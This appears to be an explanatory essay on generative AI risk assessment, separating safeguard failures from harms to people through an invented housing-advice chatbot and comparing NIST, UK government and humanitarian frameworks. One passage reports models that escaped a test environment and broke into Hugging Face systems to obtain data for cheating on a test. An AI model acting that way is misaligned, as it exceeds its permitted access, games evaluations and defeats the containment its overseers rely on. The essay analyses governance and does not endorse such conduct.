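# Upstream and downstream harms from generative AI: safeguard failures and their effects on people

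## What "upstream" and "downstream" mean in a risk assessment

Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot, that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Before offering such a system to the public, an organisation usually carries out a risk assessment to work out what could go wrong, how likely that is and how bad it would be. For generative AI, the assessment has two parts. In the "upstream" part, assessors examine whether the system's protections can let through an answer that is wrong, biased or harmful. In the "downstream" part, they examine what happens to the people those answers affect. Other writers use both terms with quite different meanings.

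In this invented example, a city runs a housing-advice chatbot on its website. Tenants ask it about rent increases, repairs, eviction notices and help with arrears. The city buys access to the language model from a company and adds a searchable collection of its own housing guidance and a filter that screens the answers. A housing officer reviews the answers the filter flags.

### The basic terms

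A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a faulty output or to stop it before it reaches someone. The chatbot has at least four: the safety training the company gave the model, the search through the city's guidance, the filter and the housing officer. A faulty output is one that is inaccurate, biased or harmful by the standard the city has set for the service. Without a standard, "faulty" has no fixed meaning, because an answer that would do for a general chat about renting may be far too vague for someone holding an eviction notice.

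A user is someone who asks the system questions. An affected person is anyone whose interests an output affects, often including people who have never used the system. If the chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she may stop paying rent until the boiler works, the mistake can hurt her, her children and a landlord who has never used the chatbot. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most of them harmed people who had not interacted with the system. The cases come from two public databases that probably overrepresent sensational stories such as deepfakes (faked recordings or pictures of real people), so the finding is a poor guide to exact proportions, but it is still a good reason to consider people other than users.

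Li and colleagues define harm as "an outcome negatively affecting people and their interests". Safety engineers long used a narrower definition. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What*, say the field aimed for decades to reduce physical harm to humans, property and the environment, and that its definition of safety has recently come under scrutiny. One argument for keeping the narrower definition comes from *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, in which Fearnley and Habli contend that "safety" in AI has stretched to cover both milder harms and new kinds of harm. But a housing chatbot is unlikely to injure anyone physically. It can cause someone to lose a home, money or a fair hearing, and an assessment confined to physical injury would leave these harms out. The wider definition suits such a chatbot better, provided that the assessor grades severity separately.

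*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) takes the most useful definitions of hazard and risk from the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability that harm occurs combined with the severity of that harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives a syringe pump running at the wrong dose rate as an example of a hazard. For the chatbot, a hazard would be a wrong eviction deadline on a tenant's screen. The risk is how likely tenants are to lose something because of it, combined with how much they lose.

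Some official guidance defines risk differently. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) defines it as a potential future event "that affects your objectives", meaning the organisation's objectives. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, discuss a similar definition in ISO 31000, a general risk management standard. They consider it less relevant to AI because it concerns risk to an organisation more than risk to society. Under such a definition, a tenant's eviction enters the city's risk register only if avoiding it is one of the city's objectives. The toolkit includes a separate question about who is affected by an AI system's outputs, so a careful team would eventually identify the tenant. The tenant is harder to overlook under Guide 51 because it starts from harm.

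### Two points on one causal chain

In a risk assessment, "upstream" refers to causes and "downstream" to consequences, as if along a river. An upstream failure occurs when a safeguard does not prevent or stop an inaccurate, biased or harmful output. A downstream harm is an unintended adverse effect of an AI system's outputs or use on a person or group, whether or not a safeguard failed.

Suppose tenants in the city used to have 30 days to contest an eviction notice and now have 14, but an old leaflet is still in the guidance collection. A tenant asks about her notice, the search retrieves the old leaflet, and the model writes "30 days". The filter checks for abuse and personal data but not deadlines, so the answer goes out. The upstream failures are in two safeguards, the search and the filter. The tenant believes the answer and files her objection on day 20. The court rejects it and she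 loses her flat, which is the downstream harm. No test of the chatbot would reveal whether she checks the date with anyone or whether the court ever accepts late objections, yet both affect whether the wrong answer leads to harm.

Touzet and colleagues call laying out such steps "scenario building," and they pair it with an estimate of how likely and how severe each scenario is. They complain that published estimates of AI risk mostly measure what a model can do, and they point out that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its result. A safeguard's test score is also an input. Even if the city knows how often the filter misses a bad answer, it can't estimate the effect on evictions until somebody has worked through the steps in between.

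People sometimes confuse upstream causes with downstream harms. *Risks vs. Harms* (Pownall and Kanayama, 2025) mentions a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. A fail-safe is a safeguard, so an inadequate one is an upstream cause. An assessor who lists it as a harm may mark the harm as resolved once engineers repair the fail-safe, and never find out what happened to the people who got the bad answers.

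The word "hazard" is harder to place in the causal chain. McDermid and colleagues use it for the proximate cause of harm, the last step before someone gets hurt. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) places it much earlier, at the model's capabilities, and acknowledges that this choice is somewhat subjective. Two competent teams could therefore draw the same chain but label different links as the hazard. Upstream failure and downstream harm are easier to place, because a team can check whether a faulty output got past a safeguard and whether someone is worse off.

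Several works use "downstream" in this causal way. Li and colleagues trace each harm from the failure behind it "to the downstream impact it had on people and society". Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, discusses legal liability in terms of a causal link to "the downstream harm". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* expresses the same idea with risk pathways that run from "source aspects" to "terminal aspects". However, "upstream failure" and "downstream harm" are not a standard pair of terms, so a city that uses them in a contract should define them there.

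### Two other meanings of the same words

In business, upstream and downstream usually describe a place in the supply chain. A provider develops a model or AI system and supplies it to others, and a deployer uses it in a particular service. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, by BSR, a nonprofit that advises companies, makes separate recommendations for suppliers, developers of foundation models (the large general models on which others build), "downstream developers" and deployers. The title of *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) uses the word in the same sense, for developers who build products on other people's models. In this usage, the city is downstream of the model company regardless of what goes wrong or who is legally responsible.

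McDermid and colleagues use "upstream" and "downstream" to describe two kinds of safety work. In upstream work, developers test general models for dangerous capabilities, have experts attack them, and add guardrails, mostly without a particular application in mind. Downstream work is traditional safety engineering, which assesses a product where people will use it. They give the example of a humanoid robot in a care home, which works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force of its grip. In a factory, the people most at risk are maintenance staff, whose main need is a reliable way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

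McDermid and colleagues compare failure rates in safety engineering with those of language models. Safety engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure per million hours, while attempts to make a language model break its rules succeed tens of percent of the time in some evaluations. McDermid and colleagues add that the acceptable rate depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

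The old leaflet shows how far the meanings can come apart.

| Sense | Upstream | Downstream | Where the old leaflet belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | A safeguard fails | A person suffers harm | Upstream: it made a safeguard fail |
| Supply chain | The provider | The deployer | Downstream: the city put it in the collection |
| Safety work, in McDermid and colleagues | Work on general models | Assessment in the context of use | Downstream: nobody testing the general model could find it |

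The whole chain, from the leaflet to the lost flat, lies inside what McDermid and colleagues call downstream safety. If a memo blames "an upstream problem" for the wrong deadline, the city's lawyers could go to the model company even though the error is on the city's own server.

### Four combinations of failure and harm

Safeguard failures and harm to people can each occur without the other, so an assessor has four situations to look for: both together, a failure alone, harm alone, and neither.

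| | Someone suffers harm | Nobody suffers harm |
|---|---|---|
| **A safeguard failed** | The chatbot gives a tenant the old 30-day deadline. She objects too late and loses her flat. | The chatbot gives the same wrong deadline, but the tenant rings a legal advice line and files in time. |
| **The safeguards held** | The chatbot correctly explains how to apply for emergency rent support. The tenant takes the conversation itself for an application, never sends the form and falls into arrears. | The chatbot explains the application correctly, and the tenant sends the form and gets the money. |

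"Failed" means that a faulty output got past at least one safeguard. The top right cell therefore holds two kinds of event. Sometimes the housing officer catches what the filter missed, and the service as a whole has worked. MITRE (2024), an American research organisation, compares the layers of safeguards around public chatbots to slices of Swiss cheese, where each extra slice makes it less likely that a hole runs all the way through. At other times nothing in the service catches the error and the tenant happens to ring an advice line, which the city would be wrong to take credit for.

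People tend to forget the bottom left cell because there is no malfunction to find. Car engineers deal with this problem under the name "safety of the intended functionality". ISO 26262, the older standard for the electronics in road vehicles, deals with hazards that arise when a system malfunctions, and assumes that a system doing its intended job is safe. But a car that steers by cameras and machine learning can misjudge the road without having a fault, so ISO (2022), the international standards body, issued a companion standard, ISO 21448. It covers dangers from systems that work as designed but have what ISO calls functional insufficiencies, meaning that the specification left something out or the performance is not good enough for the conditions. The standard also covers confused or inattentive drivers, and misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. One of its examples is a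 driver who thinks that a function is on when it is off.

The tenant who mistook a conversation for an application made much the same error. Every sentence on her screen was true, so a better filter would not have helped. The design was at fault because it let her leave the page without learning that she had not applied for anything. Or suppose that the chatbot works so well that the city closes its telephone advice line. A tenant without internet access now gets no advice, so the chatbot's use has harmed him even though he has never used it and it has never given wrong information. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) warns aid agencies that AI systems "can cause harm even when they improve efficiency".

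Over-refusal, in which a safeguard blocks a legitimate request or a sound answer, also belongs in this cell, though it fits a little awkwardly. If a tenant writes that her landlord has threatened her and the filter rejects the message because it mentions violence, the system has released no faulty output, but she still doesn't get help.

The car safety concept only partly applies here. ISO counts poor performance by an AI algorithm as a functional insufficiency even when nothing is broken. By that reasoning, a chatbot that makes up a deadline would be working as designed, but in the table above it is an upstream failure because a faulty output got through. Only the ideas about incomplete specifications and users who misunderstand the system apply to the bottom left cell.

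Incomplete specifications also cause difficulty, because the row a case falls in depends on the standard the city has chosen. For example, a tenant may get an accurate answer in legal English that she cannot follow. The safeguards held if the standard requires only accuracy, but failed if it also requires that tenants can understand the answer. Her loss is the same either way. A deployer could therefore empty the top row of the table by setting a low standard for its outputs, and only a separate assessment of the people affected would reveal this.

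### Outputs that wrong someone by existing

In the eviction story, days pass between the faulty output and the harm, but sometimes the harm is immediate. When an image generator produces a sexual picture of a real person without her consent, the wrong to her begins with the picture, whether or not she finds out about it. Li and colleagues found that the psychological harms they linked to malicious use were largely cases of this sort, in which someone made pornographic material of a person without that person's knowledge. If harm is an outcome that negatively affects people and their interests, then she is harmed as soon as the image exists, because she has an interest in controlling sexual images of herself.

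An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, reports an argument, based on such cases, that some outputs are harmful in themselves and so are most efficiently dealt with while the model is being developed. The essay does not settle the dispute, though it finds many of the objections to governing AI through the model compelling. The argument is strong for sexual images of real people, because a measure that acts after the image exists comes too late to prevent the first wrong. The assessment still needs two entries, one for the failure of the system's safeguard and one for the wrong done to the woman in the picture. Further harm, such as someone posting the image or blackmailing her with it, can still be prevented after the image is made.

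An output that a provider classes as harmful may not have harmed anyone. For example, a model that writes an insult about an ethnic group for a tester in a closed laboratory has produced a harmful output, but quite possibly nobody is worse off. "Harmful" here means that the standard forbids the content, and the assessor still has to establish whether anyone came to harm.

### Deliberate misuse

The word "unintended" in the definition of downstream harm refers to what the city and the model company intend, so the definition still covers harm that a user causes on purpose. For example, a landlord might get the housing chatbot to write a threatening letter in the city's name to frighten a tenant into moving out. The landlord intends this harm, but the city and the model company do not. The tenant is an affected person like any other, and the safeguards failed because they let an abusive letter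 through.

The classification changes if the landlord asks for an ordinary, polite letter about ending a tenancy and then uses it to harass the tenant. This case goes in the bottom left cell because the output is not faulty and the safeguards did not fail, but the tenant is still harmed.

Several fields separate deliberate attacks from accidents. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) associates safety with unintended harm in "non-adversarial environments". ISO's standard for cars covers foreseeable misuse but excludes cyberattacks and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. Touzet and colleagues reserve the term threat modelling for scenarios with an adversary who intends to cause harm. This is a sensible way to divide the work, because attackers who fail will try something else, unlike confused users, but it doesn't justify leaving the victims of attacks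 out of the assessment.

They may well be the largest group. Li and colleagues recorded malicious use as the cause in 198 of their 499 incidents, more than any other cause, and a failure of safety guardrails in only 13. Safeguards may have failed more often than that, because the researchers worked from public reports, which did not let them examine the systems' components, and they coded whatever had contributed most directly to the harm. A faked video used for fraud is recorded as malicious use whether the system's filters failed to stop it or the system had none.

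In some cases there was probably no filter to bypass. When the researchers could identify the tool used to make a fake nude, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, and anyone who runs such a model on their own machine can leave the filter out. Although a missing safeguard cannot strictly fail, an assessor should still record an upstream failure, because nothing stopped the harmful output. The record should note that the safeguard was missing.

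## Where existing frameworks separate causes from consequences

An assessor can usually draw questions from published frameworks, and four of these suit a service like the housing chatbot. NIST, the American standards institute, lists risks specific to generative AI. The UK government has two toolkits, one for AI risks in general and one for risks from how staff and organisations use AI. SAFE AI helps humanitarian organisations decide whether to use AI at all. All four are voluntary, unlike the EU's AI Act. Each covers both safeguards and effects on people to some extent, but none covers both well enough to use alone.

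### Evaluation in layers

Before any of the four appeared, researchers had proposed separating tests of a system from studies of its effects. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), by Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes three layers of evaluation. At the capability layer, evaluators test what the system produces. At the human interaction layer, they study what happens when people use it, for example whether people believe a false answer. At the systemic impact layer, they look at effects on institutions, the economy and the environment.

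In a capability test of the housing chatbot, evaluators might ask it 500 questions about eviction and count the wrong deadlines it gives. In a study of human interaction, researchers might show tenants a mix of right and wrong deadlines and record how many tenants check the date. To study systemic impact, the city could find out whether the housing court receives more late objections than it used to.

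The first layer roughly matches the upstream part of a risk assessment, and the other two match the downstream part. The match is imperfect because some safeguards are people. For example, testing whether the housing officer notices a wrong deadline is a study of human interaction.

Most published evaluations stop at the first layer. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (2024), Rauh, Marchal and colleagues reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found that most centred on the model and ignored the wider context of its use. They also found few evaluations of anything other than text, and a lack of evaluations for several social risks. A count made today could differ, though the complaint from Touzet and colleagues suggests that the focus on models persisted into 2025. Counting evaluations also doesn't measure their quality, and one careful study of tenants could be more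 useful than fifty benchmarks. Even so, an assessor who asks a model company for its safety tests should expect many results about the model and very few about the people it affects.

### Lists that mix causes with consequences

The generative AI profile in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST labels each one by its outcome, its object or its source, so causes and consequences share a single list. Sorting them along the causal chain gives roughly this result:

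| Place on the causal chain | Risks in NIST's list |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses that let faulty outputs through | Value chain and component integration; information security |
| Faulty outputs | Confabulation (confident false statements); harmful bias or homogenization; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene, degrading or abusive content; information integrity; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
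| What people do with outputs | Human-AI configuration |
| Effects on people, property or the environment | Data privacy; intellectual property; environmental impacts |

Several risks would fit in more than one row. Information security, for example, covers both attacks on an AI system and attacks that criminals carry out with its help. NIST suggests another way to group the risks, into problems with the model, misuse by people and effects on society, and it puts data privacy in all three groups.

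NIST traces some of these risks through several steps from cause to consequence. In its account of confabulation, a model states something false, and a reader believes it because it sounds confident and then acts on it. One example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. NIST adds that the scale of such effects is hard to estimate because people use generative AI in so many ways. Estimating it is much easier for a single service like the city's, because the city knows who its tenants are and can find out how a missed deadline affects them.

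The entry on human-AI configuration includes over-reliance, which means accepting an AI output without checking it as carefully as its reliability warrants. NIST expects over-reliance to grow as the technology becomes more reliable. If the chatbot gives 50 good answers in a row, a tenant has less reason to check the next one, so improving the model can make each remaining error more dangerous.

Calling something a harm implies a comparison with how things would otherwise have been. Assessors often overlook this problem, which a footnote in the profile addresses. Suppose the chatbot answers well in English and badly in Somali. Somali-speaking tenants get a worse service than their neighbours, but they may still be better off than with no chatbot. For its examples of unequal treatment, NIST chose cases in which someone is worse off than without any AI system, because those are clearly harms.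 Assessors should be careful about using that comparison as a general test. If the city closed a telephone line with Somali interpreters when it launched the chatbot, the fair comparison is with the telephone line.

The profile has less on what happens after someone is harmed. None of the twelve risks concerns redress, meaning a way for an affected person to contest an outcome and have it corrected or be compensated. NIST's suggested actions mainly address governance, tracing where content came from, testing before release and disclosing incidents. NIST planned to revise the profile as evidence accumulated, so an assessor should check for a newer version before relying on it.

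The nine categories in the UK government's AI Risk Management Toolkit are easier to sort into safeguards and effects on people. Technical robustness and security mainly concern safeguards, with questions about poor data, unexpected inputs, gradual decline in performance, tampering with training data and failures in a supplier's product. Fairness, contestability and redress, and people and the environment concern affected people. Transparency and accountability concern both, while the financial and legal categories are largely about the organisation's own exposure.

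Some of the UK government's questions about people are more probing than anything in NIST's list of risks. On fairness, it asks whether any of the data could act as a proxy for a protected characteristic, as a postcode can for ethnicity, and whether the system is fair to people with several such characteristics. On redress, it asks whether vulnerable people can use the complaints process and whether the staff who run it have the skills and authority to put things right.

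A team could still answer every question without connecting the answers. The old leaflet with the 30-day deadline would come up under technical robustness, which includes a question about data quality. The lost flat would come up under redress, or under people and the environment. The two problems could easily end up as separate rows in a risk register, each with its own owner and 1-to-5 scores for likelihood and impact, and nobody would notice that one causes the other. A central government team is mapping the causes of common AI risks, but the toolkit's questions do not follow such a map.

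The toolkit's treatment of redress is also flawed. It defines this category of risk in terms of people's ability to contest an outcome. But in its risk appetite table, from which an organisation picks how much risk it will accept, the most cautious level rules out any project in which affected people might contest a decision. Under that table, a city could make its chatbot look safer by removing the complaints form. The UK government tells organisations to adapt the table, and they should rewrite this row first.

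### Deciding whether to go ahead

An organisation with a complete list of risks still has to decide whether to launch. In the UK toolkit, that decision depends on the organisation's chosen risk appetite, which has five levels from "averse" to "eager". At the eager level for fairness, an organisation accepts projects with a high risk of unfair discrimination if the benefits could be exceptional and it takes steps to reduce the risk. At the averse level, it accepts no such project. Equality law applies at every level, but within the law the outcome depends heavily on who sets the appetite, and tenants probably won't be involved in setting it.

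McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE AI*, leave less to the organisation's taste. They list six conditions under which an aid agency should pause, redesign or stop if it cannot fix the problem:

- Affected people have no clear way to challenge the system or obtain a remedy.
- Nobody can say who is responsible for decisions the system influences, or who may switch it off.
- The system reuses old data in ways people would not reasonably expect.
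- It would heavily affect people who cannot opt out, for example because they depend on aid.
- It would replace human judgement that the work needs.
- The main reason for using AI is urgency, cost or pressure from donors.

Testing a chatbot's answers would miss harm that these conditions cover, because none of the conditions is about accuracy. For example, a housing chatbot that never got a deadline wrong could still meet the fourth condition if the city had closed its telephone line, leaving tenants with nowhere else to go.

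An organisation using SAFE AI works through four stages, each with a gate. At the end of the first stage, problem definition, it asks whether the problem is real, whether the data are good enough and whether AI is the right tool, then makes a go/no-go decision. At the end of the design stage, reviewers examine the planned system and its safeguards. At the end of development, they compare test results with what the design specified, and can still halt the project. The last gate is a review that continues for as long as the system runs and leads to a decision to continue, change, pause or withdraw it.

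Two rules make it harder to pass the gates without proper scrutiny. The team that builds the system may not also approve its launch, and the organisation must write down before launch what performance it considers acceptable. McElhinney and colleagues point out that without such a baseline nobody can tell later whether the system has got worse. They also acknowledge that the process will produce "an assured answer to the wrong question" if a team starts with a badly defined problem.

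The amount of work depends on a system's risk tier, which depends mostly on the consequences for people. Tier 1 covers internal uses where the advice is easy to reverse, and the work takes one or two days. Tier 2 covers systems that influence priorities or operational decisions while a person keeps oversight, and the work takes one or two weeks. Tier 3 covers systems that directly affect people's access to assistance, protection or information, and the work has no fixed end. The same technology can belong in different tiers. Machine translation of a report is usually low risk, but live translation during medical triage could lead to a death. If the organisation is unsure which tier applies, it uses the higher one.

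The housing chatbot would be in Tier 3, because tenants use it directly to learn about their rights. Under SAFE AI, a human expert should treat the AI's outputs as recommendations to evaluate, unless an error would do little harm. But the housing officer sees only the answers that the filter flags. A strict reading of the rule would require the officer to approve every answer about eviction, or the city to limit the chatbot to questions where a mistake would do little harm. This is a demanding standard for a busy advice service, but it would require the city to say which answers it is willing to send unchecked.

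SAFE AI gives much less guidance on how to find out whether a safeguard works. McElhinney and colleagues prescribe no testing methods and tell organisations to follow their existing practice, but an agency that has never tested a language model has none to follow. They do require affected communities to take part in the tests for the higher tiers and for systems that communities use directly. Independent audits are still being planned, so for now each organisation applies the framework to itself.

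### A recruiter who trusts the scores

Many safeguards depend on a member of staff who checks the AI's work. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) deals with how such checks break down. Its authors work in the Cabinet Office team behind Assist, a generative AI tool for UK government communicators. By "hidden" risks they mean unintended consequences that stay out of sight until they grow into an obvious problem. They sort these risks into six categories:

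- Quality assurance: people use inaccurate or mediocre outputs in their work.
- Task-tool mismatch: people use a tool for something it does badly or was never meant to do.
- Perceptions, emotions and signalling: the arrival of AI worries staff or the public, or sends a message the organisation did not intend.
- Workflow and organisational challenges: AI changes how people work, sometimes for the worse.
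- Ethics: the use of AI threatens legal rights or ethical standards.
- Human connection and technological overreliance: an organisation removes people from work that needs them.

Some of these risks involve no faulty output. In one scenario, an employee called Marco loses all his easy tasks to AI and spends every day on demanding ones. The tools work perfectly, but he ends up exhausted. An assessor who thinks only about customers can forget that staff are affected too.

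The scenario about recruitment does involve a faulty output. Sarah, a hiring manager, has an AI tool that gives each job application a score and a short rationale. Her organisation requires managers to check the scores before choosing whom to interview, but makes the training optional. Sarah reads the scores and rationales, finds them plausible and changes nothing. She assumes her employer would only provide a tool it could trust, and doesn't ask a second assessor to check them. If the tool is biased and other managers do as Sarah does, discrimination becomes part of how the organisation hires.

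Government Communications traces the discriminatory result to four ordinary decisions. The organisation bought a tool to score applicants and made the training optional. Sarah trusted the scores and did not use a second assessor. The tool's bias makes discrimination possible, but the bias affects applicants only because of those decisions.

Suppose the tool marks down gaps in employment. One applicant spent three years at home with a small child. She scores 54 out of 100, below the cutoff of 60 for the interview list, and the tool's rationale is "limited recent experience". The two upstream failures are that the supplier did not catch the bias in testing and that Sarah let the score through when she checked it. The downstream harm is a lost interview for someone who never used the tool and may not know that it exists.

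Sarah's task is harder than it looks because the rationale is true. An unfair pattern may be visible only when somebody compares the scores of parents and non-parents across hundreds of applications. According to Government Communications, useful human oversight requires relevant expertise, enough time and the authority to object. Sarah lacks the expertise if she skipped the training, and she may lack the time, since saving time is part of the tool's appeal. But even a well-trained manager with enough time could miss the pattern by approving each score separately.

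The organisation therefore needs to check the results as a whole. Counting how many scores managers change would not be enough, because a year without changes could mean either that the tool is good or that managers are not reviewing the scores. Government Communications suggests regularly comparing decisions made with AI to those made by people alone. This would reveal differences, but agreement would not show that the tool is fair, because human recruiters may penalise the same career gaps.

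The other frameworks would highlight different parts of the case. NIST has separate entries for harmful bias, which would cover the tool, and over-reliance, which would cover Sarah. The UK government's question about proxies could lead an assessor to examine the career gaps, and its questions about redress could lead them to consider the applicant. Under SAFE AI, the tool looks like Tier 2 because a person keeps oversight. If that oversight exists only on paper, the tool is effectively choosing who gets an interview, and the organisation should treat it as Tier 3.

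The two UK toolkits differ on warnings. In its 2026 toolkit, the UK government suggests telling users that they rely on outputs at their own risk and must verify them, and it classes this as transferring the risk. Government Communications compares such notices to "may contain nuts" labels, which many people with allergies miss, and doubts that they are enough on their own. Sarah's case supports this doubt, because her employer already required managers to check the scores and this made no difference for the applicant.

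The hidden-risks toolkit also offers her little help. None of its six categories covers redress, and under each one the reader has to consider how the risk could threaten the AI project's success. The ethics category includes harm to individuals, but also the worry that a public uproar would make the benefits of AI harder to realise.

The scenarios are also thought experiments, which Government Communications invented because there were few past cases to learn from. They show how harm could come about, but not how often it does. The Assist team also had few past cases to draw on when it assessed its own tool. It listed more than 100 hypothetical risks, cut them to 33 by judging how likely and how severe each was, and later demoted some that had not happened.

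### Whether risk belongs to the model

Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that much of the debate about AI treats risk as an objective property of models, when people have chosen which risks to name, measure and address. If the risk is in the model, managing it becomes a job for the company that built the model and the experts who test it, while rights, accountability and remedy receive less attention. Domino and Weedon also object to words like "safeguards" and "mitigations", which they think put technical solutions and companies' own risks ahead of the rights of individuals.

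One of their examples is an incident in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on a test. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". An independent investigation excluded governance from its scope but still described several human choices that had contributed to the break-in. OpenAI later acknowledged that one of its teams had noticed an agent from the experiment on the internet in May. An account that covers only the model would leave out the people who set up the experiment and those who could have stopped it earlier.

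Their other example supports the argument less well. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its new models after a US government order, which officials justified by citing a possible jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's restrictions. Domino and Weedon note that discussion centred on capabilities and risk thresholds, and that the government gave no clear process or standard of evidence. The focus on capabilities was to be expected, because the government and the company were disputing a danger in the model. The lack of a clear process is an accountability problem, but the case involved no injured person waiting for a remedy.

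The objection applies to the four frameworks to different degrees. It barely applies to SAFE AI, which treats the absence of redress as a reason to stop. The UK government's toolkit has a category for redress, although its appetite table is badly drafted. The objection applies more to NIST's list, although NIST does say that many risks originate in human behaviour. It applies most to evaluation practice, because so many of the 200 evaluations in the 2024 review centred on the model. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of British members of parliament and peers, also lists the lack of an effective remedy among the problems with existing protections.

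Testing models is still worthwhile because a single test can cover every later use at once. Companies reuse a small number of foundation models, and NIST warns that problems in these models can spread to everything built on them, which makes the models possible single points of failure. If a model gives worse answers in Somali than in English, then so may the housing chatbot, clinic booking service and school homework helper built on it. The model company can find the weakness once and correct it in the model, whereas the three organisations would each have to discover it separately and probably couldn't retrain the model. Testing the model also protects people who will be affected by services that don't exist yet and so can't be assessed in context.

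This benefits the people Domino and Weedon are worried about, since a tenant who never receives the wrong deadline does not need a remedy. But the test covers only faults in the model, so it can't find an old leaflet on the city's server, optional training in Sarah's organisation or a closed telephone line. Its results may also stop being valid when the company updates the model or a deployer adapts it. If a wrong answer still reaches a tenant, a good test result doesn't give them anyone to complain to. Model tests are therefore worth demanding from a supplier, but Domino and Weedon's objection is a sound reason not to accept them as a substitute for redress.

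### Choosing and combining frameworks

The frameworks have different strengths, and most services need parts of more than one.

| Framework | On safeguards | On people | Main gaps | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI profile, NIST | Types of faulty output, attacks, weak components from suppliers | Over-reliance, privacy, unequal performance between groups | Redress is not among the twelve risks; causes and consequences share one list | Deciding which faulty outputs to test for |
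| AI Risk Management Toolkit, UK government | Robustness, security, data quality, supplier failures | Fairness, redress, well-being, vulnerable users | No link between a cause and its consequence; the appetite table treats complaints as the danger | Keeping the main risk register of a public body |
| SAFE AI, McElhinney and colleagues | Gates, a performance baseline, separate sign-off | Redress, inability to opt out, participation of affected communities | No testing methods; no independent audit yet | Deciding whether to launch, pause or stop |
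| Hidden AI Risks toolkit, Government Communications | Whether human checks work in practice | Effects on staff, loss of human contact, discrimination | No category for redress; consequences often framed as threats to the project | Services in which staff use or check AI outputs |

If the city worked through all four frameworks in full, it would answer many questions twice. It could instead keep its register in the UK government's toolkit, use NIST's list to decide what its tests should look for, and take the questions about the housing officer's work from Government Communications. It could then use SAFE AI's six conditions to decide whether the launch goes ahead.

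The assessor records each risk in one row with two entries. The first is how a safeguard could fail, and the second is who would be worse off and how that person could get the outcome corrected. For the old leaflet, the first entry is the search and the filter, and the second is the tenant who files too late. For the closed telephone line, the first entry is "no failure needed" and the second is the tenant without internet access. If the same entry is blank in many rows, the chosen framework covers that side poorly, and the assessor should borrow questions from another framework.

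The conditions for refusal stay outside this register because a good score elsewhere cannot cancel them. For example, the city should hold back the chatbot until tenants can challenge a wrong answer, even if it is rarely wrong.

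## Testing whether safeguards stop inaccurate, biased and harmful outputs

The assessor records in each row of the register how a safeguard could fail. Someone then has to test the service to find out whether the safeguard does fail, and how often. Tests of the housing chatbot should measure how often it would give tenants a wrong deadline, and check whether it gives some tenants worse answers than others and whether it would help someone cause harm.

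### The safeguards in order

The first safeguard, safety training, is in place before a tenant types anything. Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. In post-training, which includes safety training, developers adjust the model so that it answers helpfully, refuses dangerous requests and makes fewer false statements. Safety training makes bad answers less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it tends to fail on requests unlike the examples the developers used. The city can't retrain the model, so the model's safety depends partly on which supplier the city chooses. In an audit by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026), attempts to get round the safety training succeeded 2% of the time against Anthropic's model and 62% of the time against Google's Gemini.

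The next step is retrieval, in which software searches the city's guidance for pages that match a tenant's question and passes the best matches to the model along with the question. This can go wrong because the collection is out of date, the search returns the wrong page, or the model misstates the right page. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC, includes examples. Microsoft's Copilot told BBC testers that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Gemini cited a White House page on American tariffs but wrongly described a punishment for inaction on fentanyl trafficking as a tariff on fentanyl-related goods.

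The deployer also writes standing instructions, often called a system prompt, which the model receives with every question. The city might tell the model to answer only from its guidance and to say when the guidance has no answer. Instructions influence the answer, but nothing forces the model to follow them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. Instructions can also make answers worse. When the Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, tested models on questions about public services, giving the models examples to follow made their answers shorter and less accurate.

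A filter is a separate program that checks the question before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. It can only catch what its designers built it to detect, which is why the city's filter lets wrong deadlines through. It may also miss a danger that becomes clear only over several messages. A stricter setting stops more faulty answers but also causes more over-refusal.

At the last stage, a person reads the answer before releasing it. Reviewers can miss errors, as Sarah did with the job applications, and the housing officer never sees errors that the filter doesn't flag.

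### Testing the whole service

A useful test has the same four steps for any fault. Testers define the fault, build realistic cases, run them through the service as deployed, and grade the results.

The definition of a faulty answer has to be written before anyone sees the chatbot's answers, or the testers will be tempted to excuse whatever it produces. "Inaccurate" is too vague for the city. A better definition would count an answer as faulty if it gives a wrong deadline, amount or condition, or leaves out something that would change what the tenant should do.

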